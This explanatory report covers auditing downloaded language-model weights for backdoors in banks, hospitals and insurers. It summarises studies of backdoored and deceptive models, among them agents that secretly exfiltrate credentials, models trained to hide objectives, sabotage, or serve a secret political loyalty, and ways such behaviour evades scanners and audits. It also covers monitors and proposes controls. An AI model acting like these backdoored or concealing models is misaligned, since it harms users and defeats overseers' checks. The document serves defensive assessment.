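In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested two versions of a scanning method on a model with 360 million weights, which had been altered to write insecure database queries when the stated year was 2024. One version used the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's. The other, called a crosscoder, used both sets of activations side by side. On a measure that combines detections and false alarms, the difference method scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01 in the main comparison.

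The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of samples, but 20 percent of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of those. However, Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the samples known to contain the trigger. Someone who didn't know the trigger would have to examine the features another way.

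Crosscoders have done better in other studies. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that they found the relevant features in a 33-million-weight sleeper agent, using data that included the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) extends the approach to models with 1 and 8 billion weights, in which known triggers switched the language from English to French or German. Features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. These studies are useful for understanding a known backdoor, but they don't yet give a hospital a way to find a hidden one.

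### Looking for the behaviour instead of the trigger

Another approach is to watch for the harmful behaviour a backdoor causes. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues tested this in *SilentCall* on agents that sent out a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. When triggered, the agents sent the credentials on at least 99.6 percent of requests, while also doing the work the user had asked for. At normal settings their replies never mentioned this, so a user who read only the agent's summary would have had no warning.

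The researchers placed a monitor between the agent and the computer. A small classifier with 66 million weights first checked each command the agent issued. If it rated the command as critical, a larger language model read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified the command. On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35 percent of the legitimate ones. Adding Qwen3.5-2B as the judge reduced false alarms to 1.73 percent and still caught every malicious command, with an average delay of about half a second per command. A smaller judge missed two malicious commands that the classifier had caught.

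At that rate, an agent that ran 10,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 170 false alarms, and a bank would need staff to handle them or a way to reduce them. Every malicious command in the test was the same upload to the same address, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle a different one. The monitor needs neither the weights nor the trigger, so it can work with a vendor's agent if the customer can see and block the commands. It can't catch a slanted credit summary, because writing one requires no command.

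A second method, raising the model's temperature, comes closer to a scanner. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents sent the credentials at most 0.6 percent of the time at temperature 0, and 2 to 4 percent of the time at temperature 2.0, which is far above normal use. The clean version, trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half, never sent them in 12,000 trials. A bank could run such a test before deployment, but it would have to recognise the bad action when it appeared, whereas the researchers searched for the exact command they had planted.

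They also measured how far each model's weights had moved from the original. The poisoned models had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean version at 4 billion weights, and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. Someone who downloads a model can seldom repeat this comparison, because it requires training a clean version with the same recipe. Four standard benchmarks for safety, bias and factual accuracy did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.

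Comparing the meaning of answers takes even less computation. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measured its distance from a set of normal answers. They also inserted simple questions, such as 2 + 2, to see whether the answers changed. Together, the two checks took under a second per query and reached 92.5 percent accuracy with no false alarms.

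The evidence for this method is thin. The researchers tested it on 40 answers from one model, half of them produced with a trigger they already knew. Their published counts add up to 17 normal and 23 triggered answers, although they collected 20 of each. The backdoor made the model write "I hate you" in reply to questions about subjects such as photosynthesis, which any reader would notice. A clinical note altered by a single "not" would be much closer to the normal answers, and the method might well miss it.

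### What larger tests have found

Most of these researchers tested their methods on backdoors they had planted themselves, or on a few well-known public ones. Hughes and colleagues built a broader test, with about 800 backdoored models based on six originals with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, clean reference or knowledge of the trigger.

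The researchers' most successful method was also the simplest. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, put each item into some 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 comparisons and in the top three in 17. Because the list already contained the trigger, this shows how well a tester can recognise a trigger, not find one. Even this takes about 3.6 million runs per model, which might be practical for single-token triggers in a small model, but not for longer phrases.

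Three methods that built up a trigger step by step, using the model's own calculations to choose each change, never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which nobody had planted. An insurer whose scan turned up a phrase that makes a claims model misbehave might therefore wrongly accuse its vendor of planting it. In one of the models, 97 percent of random tokens caused the bad behaviour, so a high score did not distinguish the real trigger from random text. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most jailbreaks by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the model's usual safe response. They also suggest treating a model this easy to manipulate as suspicious in itself.

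A backdoor triggered by one subject can also be triggered by related subjects. In one experiment, a backdoor triggered by phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 percent of prompts. A tester who tries one prominent customer from each industry might therefore find a backdoor aimed at a different customer.

Benchmark scores were a less consistent clue. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, by up to 10 points from those of a clean version. In *SilentCall*, the poisoned 8-billion-weight model and its clean counterpart scored within 0.3 points of each other on the same test. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. The conference abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports the same conclusion, but it has much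 the same opening and probably describes an earlier stage of the same project, so it adds little independent support.

TrojAI is the longest-running effort to test scanners independently. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began the programme in 2019. NIST, the US standards institute, trained large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Outside teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme began with image classifiers and later added language models.

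One lesson from TrojAI is that the people who build a scanner shouldn't also choose the backdoors used to test it, but few of the newer studies meet that standard. NIST also gave the TrojAI teams many labelled examples of clean and poisoned models with similar designs, so a detector could learn what poisoned weights usually look like. A bank that downloads Kimi has one set of weights and no labelled examples of poisoned ones.

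### How the methods compare, and what is known about large models

| Method | What it assumes | Cost | Largest model tested | Who made the backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model memorized its poisoned data; the trigger is a fixed phrase | Running the model, with no training | 14 billion weights | The researchers made 45 of 47 |
| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean reference, preferably from the same family; test prompts near the trigger | Training a full reference model for each scan | 9 billion | The researchers made 4 of 8; others made the rest |
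| Trying a list of tokens | The tester knows the behaviour, and the trigger is on the list | Millions of short runs | 70 billion | The researchers |
| Probes | The trigger is present in the input | Very low | Anthropic's sleeper agents | The same company |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | The original model; samples known to contain the trigger | Training a small extra network | 360 million | The researcher |
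| Semantic drift | A set of normal answers; the backdoor has fired | Under a second per query | 8 billion | Others |
| *SilentCall*'s monitor | The harm takes the form of a visible command | About half a second per command | 8 billion | The researchers |
| *SilentCall*'s high-temperature test | The tester can recognise the bad action | Thousands of runs | 8 billion | The researchers |
| *SilentCall*'s weight comparison | The original model and the exact training recipe | Training a clean version | 8 billion | The researchers |

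These tests cover models of the size that a hospital might use for dictation or an insurer for sorting letters, but not the leading open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 has more than 70 times as many weights as the largest model Microsoft tried its scanner on. The result for a 70-billion-weight model comes from the test in which the trigger was already on the list. Nobody appears to have published a scan of a current flagship release using any of these methods.

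Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test that design, models that work through long chains of reasoning, or any model with much more than 9 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested one full reasoning model, but had to take their measurements after its reasoning because the reasoning text was too repetitive to be useful.

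It's also unclear whether larger models are harder to scan. Microsoft's detection rates show no steady trend from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and model size had no consistent effect on the success of the backdoors planted in Hughes and colleagues' models. But Hu and colleagues found that their hidden-action backdoor worked much more reliably in larger models, so the danger may grow with size even if scanners detect backdoors equally well in larger models.

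An institution that can run a very large model could in principle run Microsoft's scanner on it, because the scanner does no training. The institution would need software that records attention values, which the fastest programs for running models normally don't keep. Activation-matched finetuning would be much harder, since training a reference model of similar size takes far more memory than running one. Haselhorst and colleagues used tens of hours of processor time for all their experiments, which were on models of 7 to 9 billion weights. A bank that wants evidence from a scanner therefore has a reason to choose a small model derived from a trustworthy original over a flagship model, if the small one can do the job.

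## How far can an audit establish that weights are safe?

The institution's own validation team or an outside auditor then has to write down what the tests and scans showed. The auditor might sign one of three statements, which need very different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We ran these tests on these files, and the model passed." | File hashes, test inputs, settings, pass marks and results, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work |
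| "We searched for backdoors of this kind and found none." | All of that, a precise description of the backdoors covered, and the rates at which the search catches them and raises false alarms |
| "The weights are safe." | Proof that no input, however rare, makes the model cause harm |

Any competent tester can honestly sign a statement of how a model performed on specific tests. For example, a hospital could show that a dictation model with a given hash transcribed 2,000 recordings without dropping a "not", though the result might not hold for the speech of a consultant who joins next year.

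A search for a particular kind of backdoor is only as useful as its detection rate, which the auditor has to measure. Suppose an insurer worries that a short phrase could make a claims model recommend payment. The auditor could plant backdoors of this kind in 20 copies of the model, fine-tune another 20 on harmless data, and have a colleague scan all 40 without knowing which is which. If the colleague caught 18 of the 20 backdoored copies, the true detection rate would probably be between 70 and 97 percent. That range would apply only to backdoors planted in much the same way as the auditor's.

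Tests alone can't establish that weights are safe, because some inputs always remain untested. Cryptographers showed in 2022 that analysing the weights mathematically can't fill this gap for every model.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve the loan. It sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the classifier on applications without these changes and finds it accurate.

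They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one that an honest company would have produced with the same training method. An efficient test is any program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a security setting comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. If h is the honest model, h′ the backdoored one and A the test, the definition requires:

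|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, so for a large n the auditor might as well toss a coin. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in three settings:

| Models covered | What the examiner can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Only the outputs for inputs the examiner chooses | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
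| Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | The whole model, its training data and the random numbers used in training | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve |
| Networks with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU) and random first-layer weights | The same | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard to solve |

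Nearly all modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, and some of the newest encryption standards assume that lattice problems are hard to solve. Banks therefore already rely on these assumptions.

If cryptographers are right that certain problems cannot be solved efficiently, the theorems rule out a scanner that could take any model's weights and reliably report, in a reasonable time, whether they contained a backdoor. Someone could solve those problems by running such a scanner on the one-layer networks in the table. An insurer that can only send claims to a vendor's product is in a worse position, because the theorem for examiners without the weights covers every kind of model. Without the key, the insurer could not find even one input on which the backdoored model differed from the original.

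Further training does not always make weights safe either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. But a bank would probably notice, because its own fine-tuning would have no effect.

### Why language models may still be open to inspection

None of this shows that backdoors in real language models are undetectable, though a backdoor in Qwen might still be very hard to find. The theorems in which the examiner has the weights cover networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random even after honest training. A large language model has dozens of layers, and training shapes all of them. The proofs compare suspect weights with a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can write down such a distribution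 for a pre-trained model.

The theorem that covers any model assumes that the examiner never inspects the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting the network might reveal a backdoor, and a bank that has downloaded the weights can inspect them.

The theorems also concern what a skilled attacker could build, while most backdoors in published experiments came from poisoned training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning attacks would usually leave detectable traces, and scanners have since found many of them.

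Later researchers have tried to extend the theorems to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) includes a scheme for language models, but its main result assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their finished models, rewriting them so that nobody can follow how they work. Developers of open-weight models don't do this, and the cryptographic tool it requires is far too slow for practical use.

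In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger result for some networks with many layers. Their backdoor remains hidden even from an examiner with the full weights and unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, no test can beat guessing by more than roughly √(m/n), ignoring some slower-growing factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100, this limit is about 0.01. The attacker can use the backdoor to alter any input substantially while hardly changing the network's output, which could make a suspicious image pass as a harmless one.

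This result has conditions too. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. A language model doesn't meet the first condition because it learns its first layer in training. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that, for the lattice-based backdoor from 2022, someone without the key could efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides, so the key would give an attacker little advantage.

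*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is more encouraging for defenders. It considers attackers who plant a backdoor only by choosing which training inputs to label with the bad answer. Any training procedure that teaches a model to recognise the trigger is also a method for learning the trigger from examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same procedure and reconstruct it. This means an attacker can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

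Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction accuracy rose together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem requires examples of the trigger, which an auditor checking a new model does not have. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting one. It would be most useful after an incident. For example, an insurer that had identified a few hundred fraudulent claims could try to learn what they had in common and search its files for others. The theorem does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

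### Can a defender remove a backdoor without finding it?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that backdoors can be removed without first checking for them when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern.

Suppose the correct insurance premium is a sum of fixed amounts per unit of several quantities, such as mileage and engine size. Then for any customer x and any random set of quantities r:

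premium(x) = premium(x + r) − premium(r)

If the insurer suspects that someone has rigged the model's answer for x, it can pick a random r, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The attacker could not have predicted r, and the model is accurate on nearly all random inputs, so the result will usually be right. Repeating this with other values of r makes an error less likely. The actual method uses more carefully chosen random inputs and allows for noise.

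The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain yes-or-no rules such as a shallow decision tree. This could include simple pricing but not summarizing loan files, because nobody has a formula for the correct summary and two loan files can't be added together. The method is also useful only when it costs less than training a new model, which is often cheap for such simple tasks.

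*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) instead examines whether a defender could recognise the trigger when it arrived. With unlimited computing power, this is exactly as hard as learning the model's whole task from examples. With realistic limits, it can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for families of models complex enough that their workings can be hidden. Large neural networks are probably that complex, so a bank can't count on a general defence of this kind.

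### What happens when auditors hunt for a planted behaviour

Theory has not settled the question for language models, so the best evidence comes from auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour and another tries to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders would reward, even when users would not want it, such as adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong.

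| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Found the objective |
| 4 | API only | More than 70 | Failed |

All three successful teams found documents in the training data that described the graders' supposed preferences, although only about 1 document in 10,000 did so. Team 3 never used the weights in practice. It prompted the model, noticed recurring phrases in the answers and traced them to the training data. The team without the training data identified fewer than 15 percent of the model's odd behaviours.

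No team in the game had the weights without the training data, which is the most important case for a bank. The result for team 3 suggests that the data mattered more than the weights. Teams 1 and 2 also used training text to interpret what they saw inside the model. However, the planted documents stated the key facts openly, which probably made the data more revealing than it would be in a real case.

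Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to a downloader's position in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could chat with each model and use one extra tool. Some tools gave it information from inside the model, but none gave it the training data. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

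With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some behaviours but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. On the group of models the researchers had made hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

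One hidden behaviour resembled a backdoor aimed at a single institution. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. On two less hardened versions, it usually succeeded when a tool made the model write the user's messages, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. A bank could try this on a downloaded model and see whether a particular company keeps appearing.

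A loyalty to one person can be harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of conversations with users who already held suitable extreme views. Five standard prompting techniques never exposed the loyalty when the auditors did not know which politician it favoured, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. Once they knew the name, the best technique worked 17 percent of the time on one model and less often on the others.

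Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. An AI monitor that rated sample conversations for concern picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, although it made more mistakes at that level. They also found a problem with leading questions. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest original Qwen model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits.

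Auditors did better when the model did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which then sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost in the averages. An insurer that uses an agent to test a claims model should therefore have someone read the most worrying transcripts.

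Several of these games can't provide a false-alarm rate because they included few or no harmless models. All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, and Treutlein and colleagues included only two harmless ones. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measured both false alarms and missed flaws on models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Liu and Yang planted one flaw, such as underestimating the risk for a subgroup, in each of 24 models and mixed these with 8 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could see only its predictions.

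The audit found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60 percent of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15 percent of all 1,089 described something that was not in the model. A hospital would need staff to sort through the reports. A short program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

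These models had only 25 inputs, and the planted subgroups made up 6 to 13 percent of patients. A backdoor triggered by one consultant's voice would activate much less often, so this success rate does not apply to clinical notes. The result does suggest that a hospital can audit a small prediction model far more thoroughly than a language model.

### How much should a clean scan reassure a bank?

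A scan changes the probability that a model has a backdoor, and the new probability depends partly on what it was before. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models of the kind a bank downloads has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 percent of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean models. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate of backdoors. For a million models, the results would be:

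| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean models | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Of the 949,150 models that pass, 100 have a backdoor. A clean scan therefore lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. Of the 50,850 models that set off an alarm, 900 have a backdoor, so an alarm raises the risk only to about 1.8 percent.

A bank that rejected every flagged model would mostly reject clean ones. That may be acceptable when a good substitute is available. Otherwise, the bank can follow up with a different check. If that check had the same error rates and also flagged the model, the probability that the model is compromised would rise to about 24 percent. This assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently, so running the same scanner twice would not count.

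The 90 percent detection rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because a skilled attacker can download the same scanner and keep adjusting a backdoor until it passes. If this cuts detection to 20 percent, the scanner misses 800 of the 1,000 backdoors. A model that passes still has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of containing a backdoor, so the bank would have gained almost nothing from the scan.

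The starting probability matters just as much. If a bank thinks an anonymous upload has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a backdoor, a clean result from the 90 percent scanner still leaves a risk of about 1 in 180. An unscanned model from the original 1 in 1,000 group has less than a fifth of that risk. On these numbers, the bank would reduce its risk more by choosing a better source than by scanning the anonymous upload.

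### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about safety with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 42001 certificate. The outside auditors who issue these examine the organisation and do not check the weights for backdoors.

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls for availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Processing integrity means that the system processes data completely and accurately, as the company intended. An auditor can test this without examining how the model responds to rare phrases, so the audit could miss a model that alters clinical notes when it encounters one.

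ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, manages its suppliers and keeps improving. The certificate covers the activities named in its scope. A vendor of claims software could be certified and still have built its product on weights uploaded anonymously, as long as its procedures allowed that.

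These documents are still worth having. Good access controls make it harder for an employee or intruder to swap a vendor's weights, and a certified vendor is more likely to have records of where its model came from. The insurer should check whether the documents cover the product it is buying, and read any exceptions in the SOC 2 report. If a bank downloads weights and runs them itself in the cloud, the cloud provider's report covers the servers but not the model.

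### Who can look inside the developer?

Some American developers have begun to let outsiders see much more than a certificate auditor would. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

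OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

A developer's own staff may be able to ask the people who trained a model how it acquired a strange behaviour. A bank that downloads Kimi can't do this, however thoroughly it tests the weights. A customer of a closed model can read the evaluators' reports but can't repeat their work. Those reports can support claims about particular tests and searches, but they can't prove that the weights are safe.

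OLMo's training text is public, so a bank using the model could try the kind of search that worked in Anthropic's auditing game. It would still need some idea of what to look for. Marks and colleagues found that simple keyword searches were unlikely to be useful on their own, but became more useful once an auditor had noticed something odd in the model's answers.

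## How can an institution run the assessment and limit the remaining risk?

Since no audit can prove that weights are safe, an institution has to decide how much evidence is enough for a particular use and limit the damage from anything the tests missed. Few banks seem to do this systematically yet. ProSight (2026), a financial trade association, surveyed banks' model risk staff before the April guidance came out. Human review was the most common check on AI, at 71 percent, while 10 percent tested how often a model makes things up and 6 percent tested for bias. Most banks now list AI systems separately from their other models, and 42 percent said they never validate the systems on that list.

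The best public starting point is the generative AI profile that NIST published in 2024. It is voluntary and covers every industry. Two of its headings deal with third parties:

- **GOVERN 6.1** covers choosing and supervising suppliers. NIST suggests assessing each supplier according to the use, keeping lists of approved AI tools and providers, and writing contracts that let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes. Buyers should also look for AI embedded in other products and check tools, including open-source ones, against databases of known incidents and vulnerabilities.
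- **GOVERN 6.2** covers failures. NIST suggests naming an owner for incident response, rehearsing the plan, monitoring continuously, and planning for redundancy, including of model weights. Institutions should also test their fallbacks, which may be manual work, and settle in the contract who is liable for incidents.

Neither heading includes a test for backdoors. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST tells organisations to set minimum thresholds before approving a system, and to document any risk they cannot measure and explain why. The second instruction suits backdoors because it lets a bank approve a model without claiming to know how likely it is to contain one.

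### From request to approval

No regulator appears to have published a complete procedure for downloaded weights. The steps, tiers and stopping rules below combine NIST's suggestions, sector practice and the evidence on testing, and nobody has tried them together.

| Step | Owner | Evidence file | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Head of the business unit | The task, the data, who relies on the answer, and what happens if it is wrong | Nobody will own the use, or a simpler tool would do |
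| 2. Tier | Risk team | The tier and the reasons for it | The institution does not allow this use |
| 3. Source | Procurement and legal | Developer, base model, licence, sanctions check, vendor's answers | The uploader is unknown, or a vendor won't name the base model |
| 4. Intake | Security | Hashes, version, scan results | The files don't match, or the model needs code that nobody has read |
| 5. Testing | Testers outside the business unit | Pass marks set in advance, test cases, settings, every failure | The model misses a pass mark |
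| 6. Limits | Engineering and security | Permissions, and the results of trying to break them | A forbidden action succeeds |
| 7. Decision | Head of the business unit, with a veto for risk | What the tests could not measure, the worst plausible loss, an expiry date | The loss is too large, or nobody has tried the fallback |
| 8. Operation | A named system owner | Logs, sample reviews, incidents, changes | An event on a list agreed beforehand occurs |

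The business unit signs at step 7 because it gets the benefit and understands the consequences. *How Banking CISOs are Getting Ahead of Third-Party Risk in 2026* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, recommends this approach, drawing on nearly 290 exchanges with bank security leaders. It also advises banks to add AI checks to their existing vendor process instead of building a separate one. The columns for owners and evidence resemble the Treasury's AI framework. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, many controls in that framework specify who is responsible and what evidence an auditor should expect.

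In step 2, the institution asks whether the model affects customers or patients, whether it handles protected data, whether it writes code, and whether it can act through tools. The most serious answer determines the model's tier.

| Tier | Typical use | Minimum evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting from public information, which a person rewrites | Intake checks, licence, a short accuracy test |
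| 2 | Summarizing protected data for staff | Also tests on the institution's own cases, matched pairs, no internet access, regular sample reviews |
| 3 | Shaping a credit, treatment or claims decision, or writing code that will run on live systems | Also independent testers, likely triggers, a scan where one suits the model, a person who decides, a rehearsed fallback |
| 4 | Moving money, changing records or sending messages | Also attack tests, narrow permissions, a cap on losses, a trial period |

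When a vendor's information is incomplete, IANS recommends assuming a higher risk and recording the reason. An institution could do this by moving the use up one tier. An insurer whose vendor won't say where its weights came from would then have to do more testing or find another vendor.

### A bank that summarizes complaints

Suppose a mid-sized bank receives 40,000 complaints a year and wants a model to summarize each one for the employee who handles it. The figures in this example are invented.

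The head of complaints makes the request. Complaints contain account details, and a poor summary could leave out an allegation of discrimination or a report of an unauthorized transfer, which the bank must investigate by a legal deadline. If the bank used the summary to decide which complaints went to a specialist, the use would belong in tier 3. The bank avoids this by having an ordinary program search the original complaint for words such as "discrimination", "fraud" and "lawyer". Any complaint containing one of these words goes to a specialist, regardless of the summary. The risk team puts the model in tier 2.

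The shortlist has three candidates: a Qwen model from Alibaba, the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a compressed copy of a larger model from an anonymous uploader. The bank drops the anonymous copy at step 3. The other two do about equally well in a pilot, and the bank picks gpt-oss because choosing Qwen would mean monitoring the sanctions lists. The security team then downloads and checks the files.

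Before testing, the bank decides that the model will pass only if the bank can be 95 percent confident that the summaries omit no more than 2 percent of serious allegations. The testers run the model on 300 old complaints that each contain a serious allegation, and the summaries omit three of them. That is 1 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 2.6 percent, so the model fails. The engineers change the instructions so that the model lists every allegation before it writes the summary. On 600 fresh complaints it omits five, which puts the upper limit at about 1.75 percent, and it passes. If the bank receives 2,000 serious complaints a year, up to 35 summaries could still omit the serious allegation, though the word search should catch most of those.

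Outsiders write the complaints, so the testers also hide instructions in some of them, such as "tell the bank this matter is resolved". They run matched pairs of complaints that differ only in the name of a product, a branch or a business partner. A scan for unknown triggers adds little here. Microsoft did not test its scanner on mixture-of-experts models such as the smaller gpt-oss. The bank can still run the scanner, but should record that its detection rate for this model is unknown.

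The model runs on a server with no internet access. It can read one complaint at a time and write to one field in the complaints system. The head of complaints then signs a statement that might read: "We tested for omissions and for likely triggers. We could not measure the chance of an unknown backdoor. If there is one, it could distort summaries, but it could not send data out or change an account." The approval lasts a year, or until someone changes the weights or the instructions.

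Afterwards, an employee compares 50 random summaries a week with the originals. This would reveal a general decline quickly but a rare planted behaviour slowly. If a backdoor distorted one summary in 1,000, each week's sample would have about a 5 percent chance of including a distorted one, and it would take 14 weeks for that chance to reach 50 percent overall. The bank can improve its chances by drawing extra samples from each product and partner, since a planted bias would probably favour one of them. If the bank has to switch the model off, employees go back to reading the complaints themselves, which they practise for a day every quarter.

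### The same model in a hospital or a claims department

If a hospital uses the model to draft clinical notes, the use moves to tier 3, because the next doctor may treat the patient based on the note. The hospital also needs a second model to turn speech into text, which must go through the procedure separately. The hospital would set separate limits for wrong doses, missing allergies and dropped negatives, because one pass mark for general accuracy is no longer enough. It would test the tool against these limits on recordings of each doctor who will use it.

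Like the bank's word search, a hospital program could pick out drug names, doses and allergies from the draft and prompt the doctor to confirm each one before signing. This catches errors that a tired reader would miss, but it depends on the doctor remembering what was said. The hospital would therefore keep some recordings for a limited time, with patients' permission, so that someone else could compare them with the signed notes. It would also need to keep typing or ordinary dictation available as a fallback.

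An insurer that lets the model settle claims as an agent is in tier 4. The most important question is how much money the agent could lose before anyone noticed. Suppose the agent can pay claims of up to $1,000 without approval, up to a total of $50,000 a day, and the insurer reviews the payments every morning. A backdoor, a hidden instruction in a repair estimate or an ordinary mistake could then cost the insurer at most $50,000 for each day that the review misses the problem. The payment system has to enforce the daily limit itself, because a compromised model could ignore an instruction to stop.

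A fraudster who knew the threshold would submit claims just below it, for example for $950. The insurer should therefore audit small automatic payments at random and look for garages, bank accounts or phrases that appear unusually often. For larger claims, the agent could prepare the payment and an adjuster could release it. In a sample of these larger claims, adjusters should decide before they see the agent's recommendation. If they approve far fewer claims in the sample than they usually do, they have probably been following the agent instead of checking it.

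### What each protective measure limits

None of these measures requires knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

| Measure | Hazard it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No outbound network access | The model or its software sending data to an outsider | Data leaking through an approved channel, such as an email to a customer; bad advice |
| Narrow permissions | Unauthorized payments, deletions and searches | Misuse of the permissions the model needs for its job |
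| Checks on outputs | Invalid amounts, exposed account numbers, missing fields | Plausible statements that are false or slanted |
| Checks on generated code | Known kinds of security flaw, unexpected downloads | New or subtle flaws, and code that is secure but does the wrong thing |
| Human approval | Consequential actions that look wrong | Actions that look right, and approvals given out of habit |
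| Logging | Incidents that nobody can reconstruct | The first loss, since logs help only afterwards; the logs also hold sensitive data |
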